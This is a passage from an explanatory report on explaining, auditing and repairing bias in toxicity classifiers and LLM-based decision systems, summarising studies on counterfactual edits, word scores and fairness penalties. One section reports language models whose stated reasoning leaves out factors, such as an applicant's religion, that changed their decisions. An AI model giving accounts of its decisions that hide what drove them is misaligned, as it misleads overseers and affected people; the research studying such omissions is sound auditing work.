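The table shows the results for six of the models with the basic prompt. Edit size is the number of changes divided by the length of the longer text.

| Model | Reviews: label changed | Edit size | Statements: label changed | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 50% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 30% | 65% | 24% |
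| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 12% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 39% | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 27% | 80% | 21% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 22% | 94% | 23% |

The smallest Llama model rewrote half of each review, but its edits almost never changed its own classification. Larger models did much better, and across all settings the share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Still, between 6% and 18% of the edits by the two largest models failed, and a user couldn't tell which ones without rerunning the model.

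Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the decisive words before editing them. In 15 of 20 settings, this gave the edits that best matched the evidence people had marked, and in 15 it gave the smallest edits. It didn't consistently make the edits more successful. The explanations looked better without being consistently more accurate, so people who judge them by eye could be misled.

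An edit that changes the label can also be far larger than necessary, and with free text nobody can check every smaller alternative. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using descriptions with only two to four features, such as a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They ran each of seven models on every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would alter the label.

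When the researchers asked the models for a counterfactual, meaning any edit to the input that would change their own prediction, the edits nearly always worked but were the smallest possible only 2.9% of the time. OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, often by making extreme edits. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. These answers were correct but gave the user almost no information. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. In a task about predicting income, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average.

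More capable models were not clearly better at meeting both requirements at once. The newer study found that size helped, but it couldn't measure how far an edit overshot, so the two results don't conflict. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. In any case, users can easily check an edited comment by submitting it in a new conversation and, if the decision changes, undoing the edits one at a time to see which were needed.

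### Which claims each explanation can support

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, using a word's score to predict how the output would change if the word were different can be no better than guessing. Their result covers methods like SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a baseline input.

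A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the feature's real value. The feature's score must then be 0.5, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the real value, so we can't use the score to predict what a small change would do. The proof covers features that vary continuously, and the experiments used tables and images, but the neighbour comment has the same problem. SHAP gives "gay" a score of 0.47. Replacing the word with "straight" lowers the filter's score by 0.46, while replacing it with "bisexual" lowers it by only 0.10, and we couldn't have predicted that difference from the 0.47. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out.

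| Explanation | What it can support | What needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient, for BERT | The classifier is sensitive to this word in this text | Whether the word raises or lowers the score |
| LIME or SHAP score | Removing the word changes the score by roughly this much, averaged over versions of the text | What a different word in its place would do |
| Edit checked on the classifier | These two texts get different decisions | Which of several changes was responsible, and whether other texts behave the same way |
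| The same one-word swap in many texts | How often the swap changes the decision in texts like these | Bias that doesn't depend on the word, such as bias against a dialect |
| Edit by a language model to change a concept | How the classifier treats this particular rewrite | The full effect of the concept |
| A language model's unchecked account of its own decision | A guess worth testing | Any claim about how the model decides |

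A moderator with one hidden comment can usually complete the first three rows in a minute or two. Anyone claiming that the filter penalises gay people in general needs to do the work in the fourth row, using comments chosen without regard to their scores.

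## Can inspectors find a bias that nobody suspected?

Someone who suspects that a filter penalises the word "gay" can test this by swapping the word in a few hundred comments. Explanations ought to be most useful for problems that nobody suspects, such as a newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", because they can point to a word that nobody would have thought to swap. But much of the favourable evidence comes from inspectors who already knew roughly what was wrong. For example, the researchers who repaired the classifier of professors and nurses had planted the gender bias themselves.

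### A blinded study

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it matters that inspectors know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, rather than text. They planted a shortcut in the training data: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on images of children who hadn't reached puberty.

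They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. If the tag goes with class $j$, the check takes images that the model doesn't assign to $j$ and measures how often adding the tag changes its mind:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(\hat y(x+\text{tag})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Models with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models below 0.1 for every shortcut and class counted as normal. Three measures compare the explanations that these models produce:

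| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's, for images with the shortcut, and an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut | The method points to the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal models', for images without the shortcut | An inspector who never sees the shortcut gets no warning |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal models', for images with the shortcut | The method may blame the shortcut even when the model ignores it |

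Four of the methods produce heatmaps, which score pixels much as other methods score words. For these methods, Adebayo and colleagues used a similarity scale on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. On the hand X-rays, known-signal values were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. The methods therefore found a visible shortcut but missed a diffuse one, even in images that contained it. False-alarm values for the tag were 0.51 to 0.68.

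The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. One method scored 0.75, so its heatmaps gave almost no warning. The other three scored 0.35 to 0.39, so the faulty model's heatmaps looked different from the normal model's. However, an inspector usually has only one model, so they can't make that comparison.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the inspector chooses and illustrates with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones, they couldn't tell the faulty model from the normal one. Influence functions helped only if the inspector chose a test image with the shortcut and noticed that the most influential training images had it too.

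In the blinded study, 200 people assessed dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some of the 200 about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad, TCAV results, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

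| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

None of the groups that weren't warned clearly rejected the faulty model, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know what to look for. Even among the groups that were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it.

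The medians are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. The medians also don't show how many people worked out what was wrong.

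### What carries over to text

One of the study's practical conclusions applies to text as well as images. To discover a shortcut from heatmaps or word scores, an inspector normally has to see them for an input that contains the shortcut, and for the label that the shortcut supports. With a toxicity filter, the inspector has to read the word scores for a flagged comment that contains the troublesome word. If the word is rare, a random sample may not include such a comment.

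Text may be easier to inspect than images once the right comment is on the screen, because a highlighted word has an obvious meaning and a highlighted patch of an X-ray may not. The hospital tag resembles "Posting", which untrained workers removed from the newsgroup classifier though nobody had told them about it. But "Posting" was common in the training posts, and the researchers had asked the workers to mark words that shouldn't matter.

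Dialect, formality and length are more like the blurred background because they affect the whole text, so there may be no single word to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that word scores would be bad at finding these biases, but they didn't test this.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They first criticised the measures, which use a different similarity scale for each type of explanation. In one check, heatmaps of pure noise had a known-signal value of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between random images, so this weakness may depend on the images and the type of noise.

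The reply replaces the human inspector with a second classifier, which sees an explanation and judges whether it came from a faulty model. For each shortcut, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. The judge learned from explanations of 70 models of each type, and they tested it on the other 30. In theory, the error of a well-trained judge shows how different the two sets of explanations are:

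$$\text{error}\approx 1-D_{\text{JS}}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{\text{JS}}$, is 0 if faulty and normal models produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The judges were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers instead reported accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing.

On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the judge was right at least 98.7% of the time when it saw heatmaps. It was less accurate with influential training images (67.5% to 86.7%) and with concepts extracted from the model (56.9% to 72.0%). It could recognise a faulty model from heatmaps of pictures that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

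This is a good answer to the claim that the explanations contain no useful information, but it doesn't give inspectors a way to discover unknown shortcuts. The judge learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same shortcut as those in the test. A developer who could build such a collection would already know about the shortcut.

### Word scores and a list of identity terms

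Wang and colleagues studied biases that hate speech classifiers had learned from ordinary data, with no planted shortcut. They used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and selected comments that mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs because a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the comments and prompted three small language models from the Llama and Qwen families to classify them.

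For each prediction, they took the scores $a_j$ of all the identity terms in the comment and kept the one with the largest absolute value:

$$\text{reliance}(x)=a_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\underset{j\,\in\,\text{identity terms}}{\arg\max}\;|a_j|$$

If "she" scored 0.05 and "woman" scored −0.12, the reliance would be −0.12. They calculated how strongly reliance correlated with individual unfairness for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute correlations. These averages are the correlations of up to 0.66 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B on comments about race. The other models and the second collection showed similar patterns.

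Researchers disagree about how accurately such scores describe a model. Wang and colleagues measured this accuracy, called faithfulness, partly by masking the highest-scoring words and recording how much the prediction changed. The most faithful methods were not the best at detecting bias. The table shows some of the results for BERT and race.

| Scoring method | Effect of masking the top words | Correlation with unfairness |
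|---|---|---|
| DecompX, which traces each word through the layers | 16.08 | 0.40 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 13.16 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients, overall size | 4.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 |
| Deleting one word at a time, ignoring direction | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The method at the bottom of the table detected bias best, but this doesn't mean that inaccurate explanations are better, because the two tests measure different things. The faithfulness test covers every word and masks the top ones, while the bias test considers only identity terms and swaps them for others. A method that ignores direction also ranks words that support the label alongside words that oppose it, so masking them together probably cancels much of the effect. An inspector should therefore test a method on the task it will be used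 for instead of relying on a general ranking of faithfulness.

Language models also did worse than word scores when asked about bias less directly. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B name the five words that had most influenced each of its decisions. Average unfairness was 3.55 percentage points when the five included an identity term and 1.49 when they didn't. Gradient scores had separated the predictions much more clearly. When asked directly about bias, the larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 of the 4,000 predictions. Their unfairness averaged 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

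Wang and colleagues tested whether word scores could pick the fairest model. They compared seven versions of each trained model, six of them treated to reduce bias, and four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by their average reliance on identity terms in 500 comments (200 for religion), then compared this ranking with unfairness on the test set. No scoring method consistently did as well as simply measuring unfairness on the same comments, which ranked the prompted versions in exactly the same order as the test set did. They suggest that treatments against bias change the scores, so scores can be compared within one model but not between models.

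The most consistent benefit of penalising reliance on identity terms during training was a smaller gap between groups in false negatives. The penalties also worked well with older methods, such as adding copies of the training comments with the group names swapped. In BERT, swapping alone reduced average unfairness for race from 3.17 to about 0.5 percentage points, and swapping combined with one of the penalties reduced it to 0.001.

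Other biases can grow even as individual unfairness falls. Swapping alone increased the disparity in false positives from 0.5 to 5.9 points and in false negatives from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Wang and colleagues don't report these disparities for the combined treatment. They also found that penalising attention made attention scores much worse at detecting bias, while deleting one word at a time still worked. An inspector should therefore avoid the scores that the developer penalised.

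How clear people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them notice bias. In the small human study, participants found a gradient method that ignores direction easiest to interpret, rating it 3.18 out of 5 on average. But their bias ratings with this method had a correlation of only 0.12 with measured unfairness, compared with 0.43 for the best method.

All these results depend on a list of identity terms that the researchers prepared in advance. The list doesn't have to include every word for a group, as the test with a few pronouns showed, but someone must think of the group. If nobody lists sanitation workers, the procedure won't include the score for "sanitation". The study therefore supports using word scores to find affected comments once an inspector suspects a type of bias, but it doesn't test whether the scores reveal a type that nobody had considered.

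### Can people predict what the model will do?

An inspector who understands a classifier should be able to predict its labels for new texts, including labels that come from a bias. Simulation tests measure how well people can do this. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests so that explanations couldn't give away the answers. The model was also wrong in half the cases, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing each text's correct label.

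The participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a text with the model's label and predicted its label for an altered version of the text. They did this once without an explanation of the original label and once with one. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations or from practice.

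Participants predicted about 63% of the labels correctly for sentences from film reviews before they saw explanations. The table shows how this percentage changed and how participants rated each explanation, from 1 to 7, on how well it showed the model's reasons.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 |
| Anchor, a rule such as "contains this word" | +1.7 | 3.86 |
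| Steps towards an edit that changes the label | −1.9 | 3.85 |
| A similar training example | +3.7 | 4.45 |
| All four together | +3.8 | 4.47 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. On tabular data, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 points, so the test could detect a large benefit. But the margins of error for text were around 10 points, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

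One failure shows why the explanations didn't help more. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. LIME had given all the replaced words tiny weights, so its explanation gave no sign that the label would change. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made the label positive, which didn't cover texts without that word. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right.

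Participants' ratings didn't predict their success either. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The altered sentences were often unnatural, and Hase and Bansal didn't choose them specifically to look for bias. Still, the edits in the Polyjuice study were more fluent, and the graduate students there also mispredicted the model's output on many of them.

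Tests with people are slow and expensive, so later researchers have used language models as participants. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model studies explanations and sample predictions, then predicts the labels of new texts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests the reasons that models give for their own answers by having both people and language models make predictions before and after seeing those reasons.

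However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can do well in such tests without using the explanations. A language model that is good at judging film reviews could often guess a classifier's label from the review alone. Including equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, would limit this. But even a fair test with a language model wouldn't show whether a human moderator would notice a bias.

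### When a strange word is a good reason

Discovering a bias also requires people to recognise it. An odd word in an explanation may be a shortcut or useful evidence. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studies words that look wrong but help a classifier. In Amazon reviews, "problems" suggests a positive review because customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" suggests a negative one because people expect a car part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

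The researchers trained a simple classifier for each of five types of product, each on 200,000 reviews. They picked words that seemed to have the wrong sentiment or no clear sentiment, and kept only those whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate. Each of 300 participants judged four of these words, deciding whether the word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

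Without further help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time. They both chose correctly and accepted the word as evidence in only 25% of cases. Random answers would have produced the same figures. The study also mentions an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted words at random, and people invented reasons why those words mattered.

Qu and colleagues tested three tools with other participants: a pie chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews, a set of 25 reviews of each type, and a list of common phrases containing the word. The pie chart helped people answer correctly, but they didn't find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. They did best when the chart was combined with either the reviews or the phrases, and these combinations also let them see why the word was useful. None of the tools made them more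 confident.

A person who deletes every strange word from a classifier may therefore damage it. But the study's definition of a good reason can also include shortcuts. The researchers tested the words on more reviews from the same website, and "Posting" would have passed an equivalent test on newsgroup posts. A pie chart would also have made the word look like a good reason, since nearly all the training posts containing it were about atheism. Reading some of the posts would have shown that the word came from the header. An inspector who finds a strange word should read examples and, if possible, test the classifier on texts from somewhere else.

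The study also offers a way to choose which words to examine. Qu and colleagues had BART, an older language model, estimate which sentiment each word would suggest to people. Its estimates correlated at 0.91 with the participants' answers for 600 words. A program could use such estimates to list the words that a classifier uses in an unexpected way. This wouldn't expose a bias that people share, because the word would seem to have the right label.

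### Searching for biases that models don't mention

When a platform prompts a language model to classify texts, inspectors can read the reasoning the model writes before its decision, but that reasoning may leave out something that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for such omissions without a prepared list of biases. The program needs only black-box access to the model.

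The program groups similar texts and selects 30 representative ones. A language model reads these and, without seeing any decisions, proposes concepts that might affect them. For each concept, it writes instructions for making the concept more prominent in a text and for removing it. Another language model rejects concepts whose edits would change too much else in the text. This step eliminated 42% of the candidates.

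The program then submits both versions of many texts and counts the pairs that get different decisions. Suppose it tests whether a filter hides comments more often if the writer seems not to be a native English speaker. Out of 1,000 comments, the filter hides 60 only in the version with signs of a non-native speaker and 25 only in the version without them. The effect is 35 comments in 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, checks whether this could be chance:

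$$\chi^2=\frac{(60-25)^2}{60+25}\approx 14.4$$

A difference this large would occur by chance about once or twice in 10,000 tests. Testing many concepts produces accidental findings, so the program divides the usual limit of 5% by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, the limit would be one in 1,000, and this result would still be significant.

A language model also checks the reasoning for the pairs with different decisions. If more than 30% of the responses give the concept as a reason, the program drops the concept because its role isn't hidden. To save queries, the program starts with a small sample and stops testing concepts that are already clearly significant or unlikely to become so.

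Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven language models that made decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

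In the hiring task, the program found unmentioned gender bias in five of the seven models and racial bias in five. The gender biases all favoured women, and the racial biases all favoured Black candidates. Other researchers had already found both kinds of bias by hand, using the same résumés. The program also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. In the loan task, three models favoured applicants with good English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

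These last findings come closest to revealing a bias that nobody suspected, since the earlier study of the résumés hadn't covered them. But they aren't very surprising, because researchers have known since 2019 that text classifiers can penalise a dialect. An experienced auditor might therefore have thought to test language and tone.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain concepts, either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. When they repeated the loan task five times with one model, they found gender bias every time and the preference for good English four times. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect included zero for about a third of the biases reported in the main experiments, so those findings need repeating. The edits may also change more than the intended concept,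 and some of the detected preferences may be legitimate.

Inspectors of a toxicity filter would also want to keep the biases that the program discards because the model mentions them. If a filter removes a harmless comment because of the writer's dialect, the writer is no better off when the filter openly gives that reason. In the admissions task, Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases, mainly because it discussed applicants' backgrounds so often, but its decisions still depended on those backgrounds.

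Like UNMASK, the program tests only the suggestions its language model generates. But people can add their own. A platform could ask users whose comments it wrongly hid what they thought the filter reacted to, then test their answers the same way.

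## Does finding a bias lead to a repair once a classifier is in use?

Commercial moderation services still penalised identity terms in 2024, six years after Jigsaw's researchers described the problem. Publishing a finding is therefore not enough to get a bias repaired. Somebody who controls the classifier has to change it, check that the change worked, and keep checking.

Most of the evidence on repair comes from experiments, not classifiers in use. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, 14 used recruited participants or simulated feedback, and one didn't report its set-up. Only two of the 15 tried to repair BERT-type models. As of 2021, nobody had tested which kind of repair suits which task or model.

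### Training on edited texts

One repair is to change the training data. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments, a developer can have people rewrite those comments to be harmless while keeping the word, and rewrite harmless comments to be abusive. The word then appears equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested this idea on film reviews. They paid online workers 65 cents per review to reverse the verdict without making unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes. The workers changed the opinions but usually kept the genre. Suppose "horror" appears in 30 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. The edited copies add 30 positive and 10 negative reviews containing the word, making 40 of each.

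The researchers trained classifiers on about 1,700 reviews and their edited copies and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,400 unedited reviews. The table shows their accuracy on four kinds of text.

| Classifier and training data | Film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, unedited | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Support vector machine, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% |
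| BERT, unedited | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% |

The results on edited reviews exaggerate the benefit, because the same group of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. The Amazon reviews and tweets are a fairer test. BERT gained 5.1 points on the Amazon reviews and 3.6 on the tweets, but lost 1.7 points on ordinary film reviews.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such edits can also do harm. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first sentence might say that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, and the second that two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors only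 change the verb, the number is the same in both versions, and the model learns to ignore numbers. Edited data made "horror" useless as a clue in the same way, but here the model loses a real reason for the label.

Joshi and He proved this for a simplified linear model whose shortcuts are as strong, in total, as its real reasons. If the real reasons have a total strength of 1, and $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ is the share that editors change, the edits make the model worse than no edits at all when

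$$\|\mu_{r1}\|^2<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx 0.77$$

The 77% threshold wouldn't apply to a real filter, but their experiments showed the same problem. They trained RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions in which people had only inserted words. The model was 79.3% accurate on new insertions, but only 55.0% accurate on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples was 69.3% accurate on the negation edits.

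Combining all types of edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, which was to treat a negation as a sign of contradiction. Contradictions were already more common among examples with a negation, and the edits increased this imbalance. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, the models' accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training with the edits.

More varied edits gave better results on a different collection, even with the same number of training examples. Developers of a toxicity filter should therefore vary how they make abusive comments harmless. If the editors only delete slurs, the filter may learn to detect slurs and miss abuse that contains none.

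Programs can supply some of this variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger and more natural edits, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-written edits did. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) automated the whole process. Its program replaces the words that most influence a classifier, much as MiCE does, and keeps the edits that the classifier labels as intended. These edits improved accuracy on unfamiliar texts about as much as human edits did, and sometimes more.

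AutoCAD has a weakness as a repair because the faulty classifier guides it. If a filter treats "gay" as the abusive part of a comment, AutoCAD may replace "gay" and keep the insult, which would reinforce the bug. Wen and colleagues use only texts that the classifier labels correctly, but a filter can label an abusive comment correctly for the wrong reason.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

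Developers can also leave the texts alone and add a penalty for relying on identity terms, as Wang and colleagues did. In the 2020 version by Kennedy and colleagues, training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $S$ is a list of group names, $\phi(w)$ is the importance of the word $w$ in the text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the importance penalises a word for pushing the score in either direction.

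$\phi(w)$ is the average fall in the hate score when $w$ is masked, taken over many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words around $w$. Because the neighbouring words keep changing, this average mainly reflects the effect of $w$ by itself. The classifier can therefore still learn that "gay" is abusive in combination with certain other words.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained group names. They assumed none of the articles were hate speech, so every article the classifier flagged counted as a false positive.

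| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Recall on Gab posts | News articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) | 69.5% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha=1$) | 66.7% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

Deleting the group names prevented many false positives, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. The strong penalty prevented about as many false positives without making the classifier miss more hate speech. It reduced the share of flagged articles from 22.2% to 9.9%. The figures are averages over ten training runs that often differed by several points, so the small differences in F1 may be due to chance. Newspaper articles are very different from complaints about neighbours, and the penalty covers only the 25 words on the list.

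The penalty may also have replaced one shortcut with another. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by their contribution to the hate score. "Infection" and "poisoned" rose into the top 20, which makes sense because hateful posts often use dehumanising language. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection with hate, also rose 5,606 places into the top 20. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, a similar penalty narrowed one gap between groups and widened another. A developer therefore has to repeat the whole inspection after a repair, not just check the words the repair targeted.

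### How small fixes can make a model worse

An inspector who finds a strange word in an explanation can remove it, see the error disappear and move on to the next one. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether a series of such fixes improves a model. They gave 25 machine learning practitioners a classifier for film reviews and asked them to decide, for 56 words shown one at a time, whether the classifier should use each word. After each decision, the program retrained the classifier and displayed its F1 score on a development set (texts used to check progress).

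The average score on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so the practitioners had reason to think they were succeeding. On a separate test set that they never saw, the average fell from 0.774 to 0.763. This fall was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes did harm, only that the improvement on the development set was misleading. The scores went up and down along the way, even for people who ended with a better model.

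The researchers also ran 97,200 simulations on film reviews, tweets and email, with three types of classifier and several strategies for choosing words. No strategy reliably improved the results. In a few conditions, the changes helped a bad model, but it remained worse than unadjusted models.

Deleting words helped more in the newsgroup experiment, where untrained workers made the classifier much better on web pages. That classifier relied heavily on words like "Posting", which were useless elsewhere. The film review classifier had no such obvious fault, and Wu and colleagues tested it on reviews from the same collection. Deleting words is more likely to help when there is a large, clear shortcut and the developer cares about texts from other sources.

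Operators of a running filter are especially likely to make this mistake because complaints reach them one at a time. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe systems that collect users' corrections and update the model automatically. A safer approach is to collect many complaints, look for a common cause, and test the proposed fix on comments not used in the repair. For the same reason, *Orbit* (2024), a tool for designing ranking systems, shows users individual examples and overall results together.

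### Repairing a prompt

A platform that prompts a language model can try to repair it by rewriting the policy. If the model hides the complaint about the gay neighbour, the platform might add "Mentioning a person's sexual orientation is not an attack." This takes a minute and is easy to undo. But the sentence might have no effect, or might lead the model to allow abuse phrased as a neutral description.

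Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether changing the prompt reduces bias. In Chance and Chang's test, definitions in the prompt helped GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system handle reclaimed slurs. But in Okpala and Cheng's test, mentioning a tweet's dialect made the bias worse, though such an instruction may sound helpful.

Operators don't need to guess how fair a prompt is, since Wang and colleagues could rank prompts by unfairness with only a few hundred comments. A platform could write several versions of its policy and test each on harmless comments containing the word "gay", abusive comments containing it, and comments about other groups. It should also set some comments aside for a final check, since someone who rewrites a policy 20 times can fit it too closely to the test comments, as the practitioners did with their development set.

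If no prompt wording fixes the bias, the platform can switch to another model, or train one if it has access to the weights. It can also send comments with identity terms to a human moderator, which protects the people who wrote them but doesn't repair the model. The platform should record the exact prompt and model version, because a provider's update can undo the repair even if the policy stays the same.

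### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor with black-box access can show that a bias exists without knowing its cause. The auditor submits harmless comments about different groups and compares how often the service flags them. In the earlier example of group disparity, a classifier flagged 30 of 100 harmless comments about one group and 10 of 100 about another. The approximate 95% margin of error for the gap is

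$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{100}}\approx 0.11$$

The true gap for comments of this kind is therefore probably between 9 and 31 percentage points. This range is enough to report a bias but too wide to measure it precisely. With 500 comments per group and the same rates, the margin of error would shrink to about 5 points.

The auditor can't tell from these tests whether the bias comes from the training data, the prompt or a separate list of forbidden words. They also can't tell how many real comments it affects unless they know what people post on the site. A test of a moderation service doesn't show what its customers do with the scores.

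Outside auditors also have difficulty confirming a repair. If they publish all their test comments, the provider can correct the scores for those comments and leave the underlying bias in place. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some comments secret. They should score these before and after the supposed repair, and add new ones written by people from the affected group.

Findings also go out of date. A provider may change the model without notice, as Perspective's did, and after Perspective closes on December 31, nobody will be able to query the service that years of audits describe. Language also changes as people invent new insults and groups reclaim old ones, so a list of identity terms and slurs needs regular revision. Rescoring a fixed set of comments every month would reveal changes in the model, and scoring fresh comments would show whether it still works on current language.

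Outsiders can sometimes get more than black-box access. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets regulators require the very largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. It also lets approved researchers request data from these platforms. The data could help them find out how often a bias affects real users, which they can't learn from test comments.

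### Explanations that help people evade a filter

Operators have a reason to keep explanations from the public. A counterfactual explanation of a correctly removed comment is a version of it that the filter would allow. Anyone who wants to post abuse could request the explanation and post that version instead, a risk that Ross and colleagues described for their program MiCE. Word scores are less convenient for evading the filter, but they still show which words to disguise.

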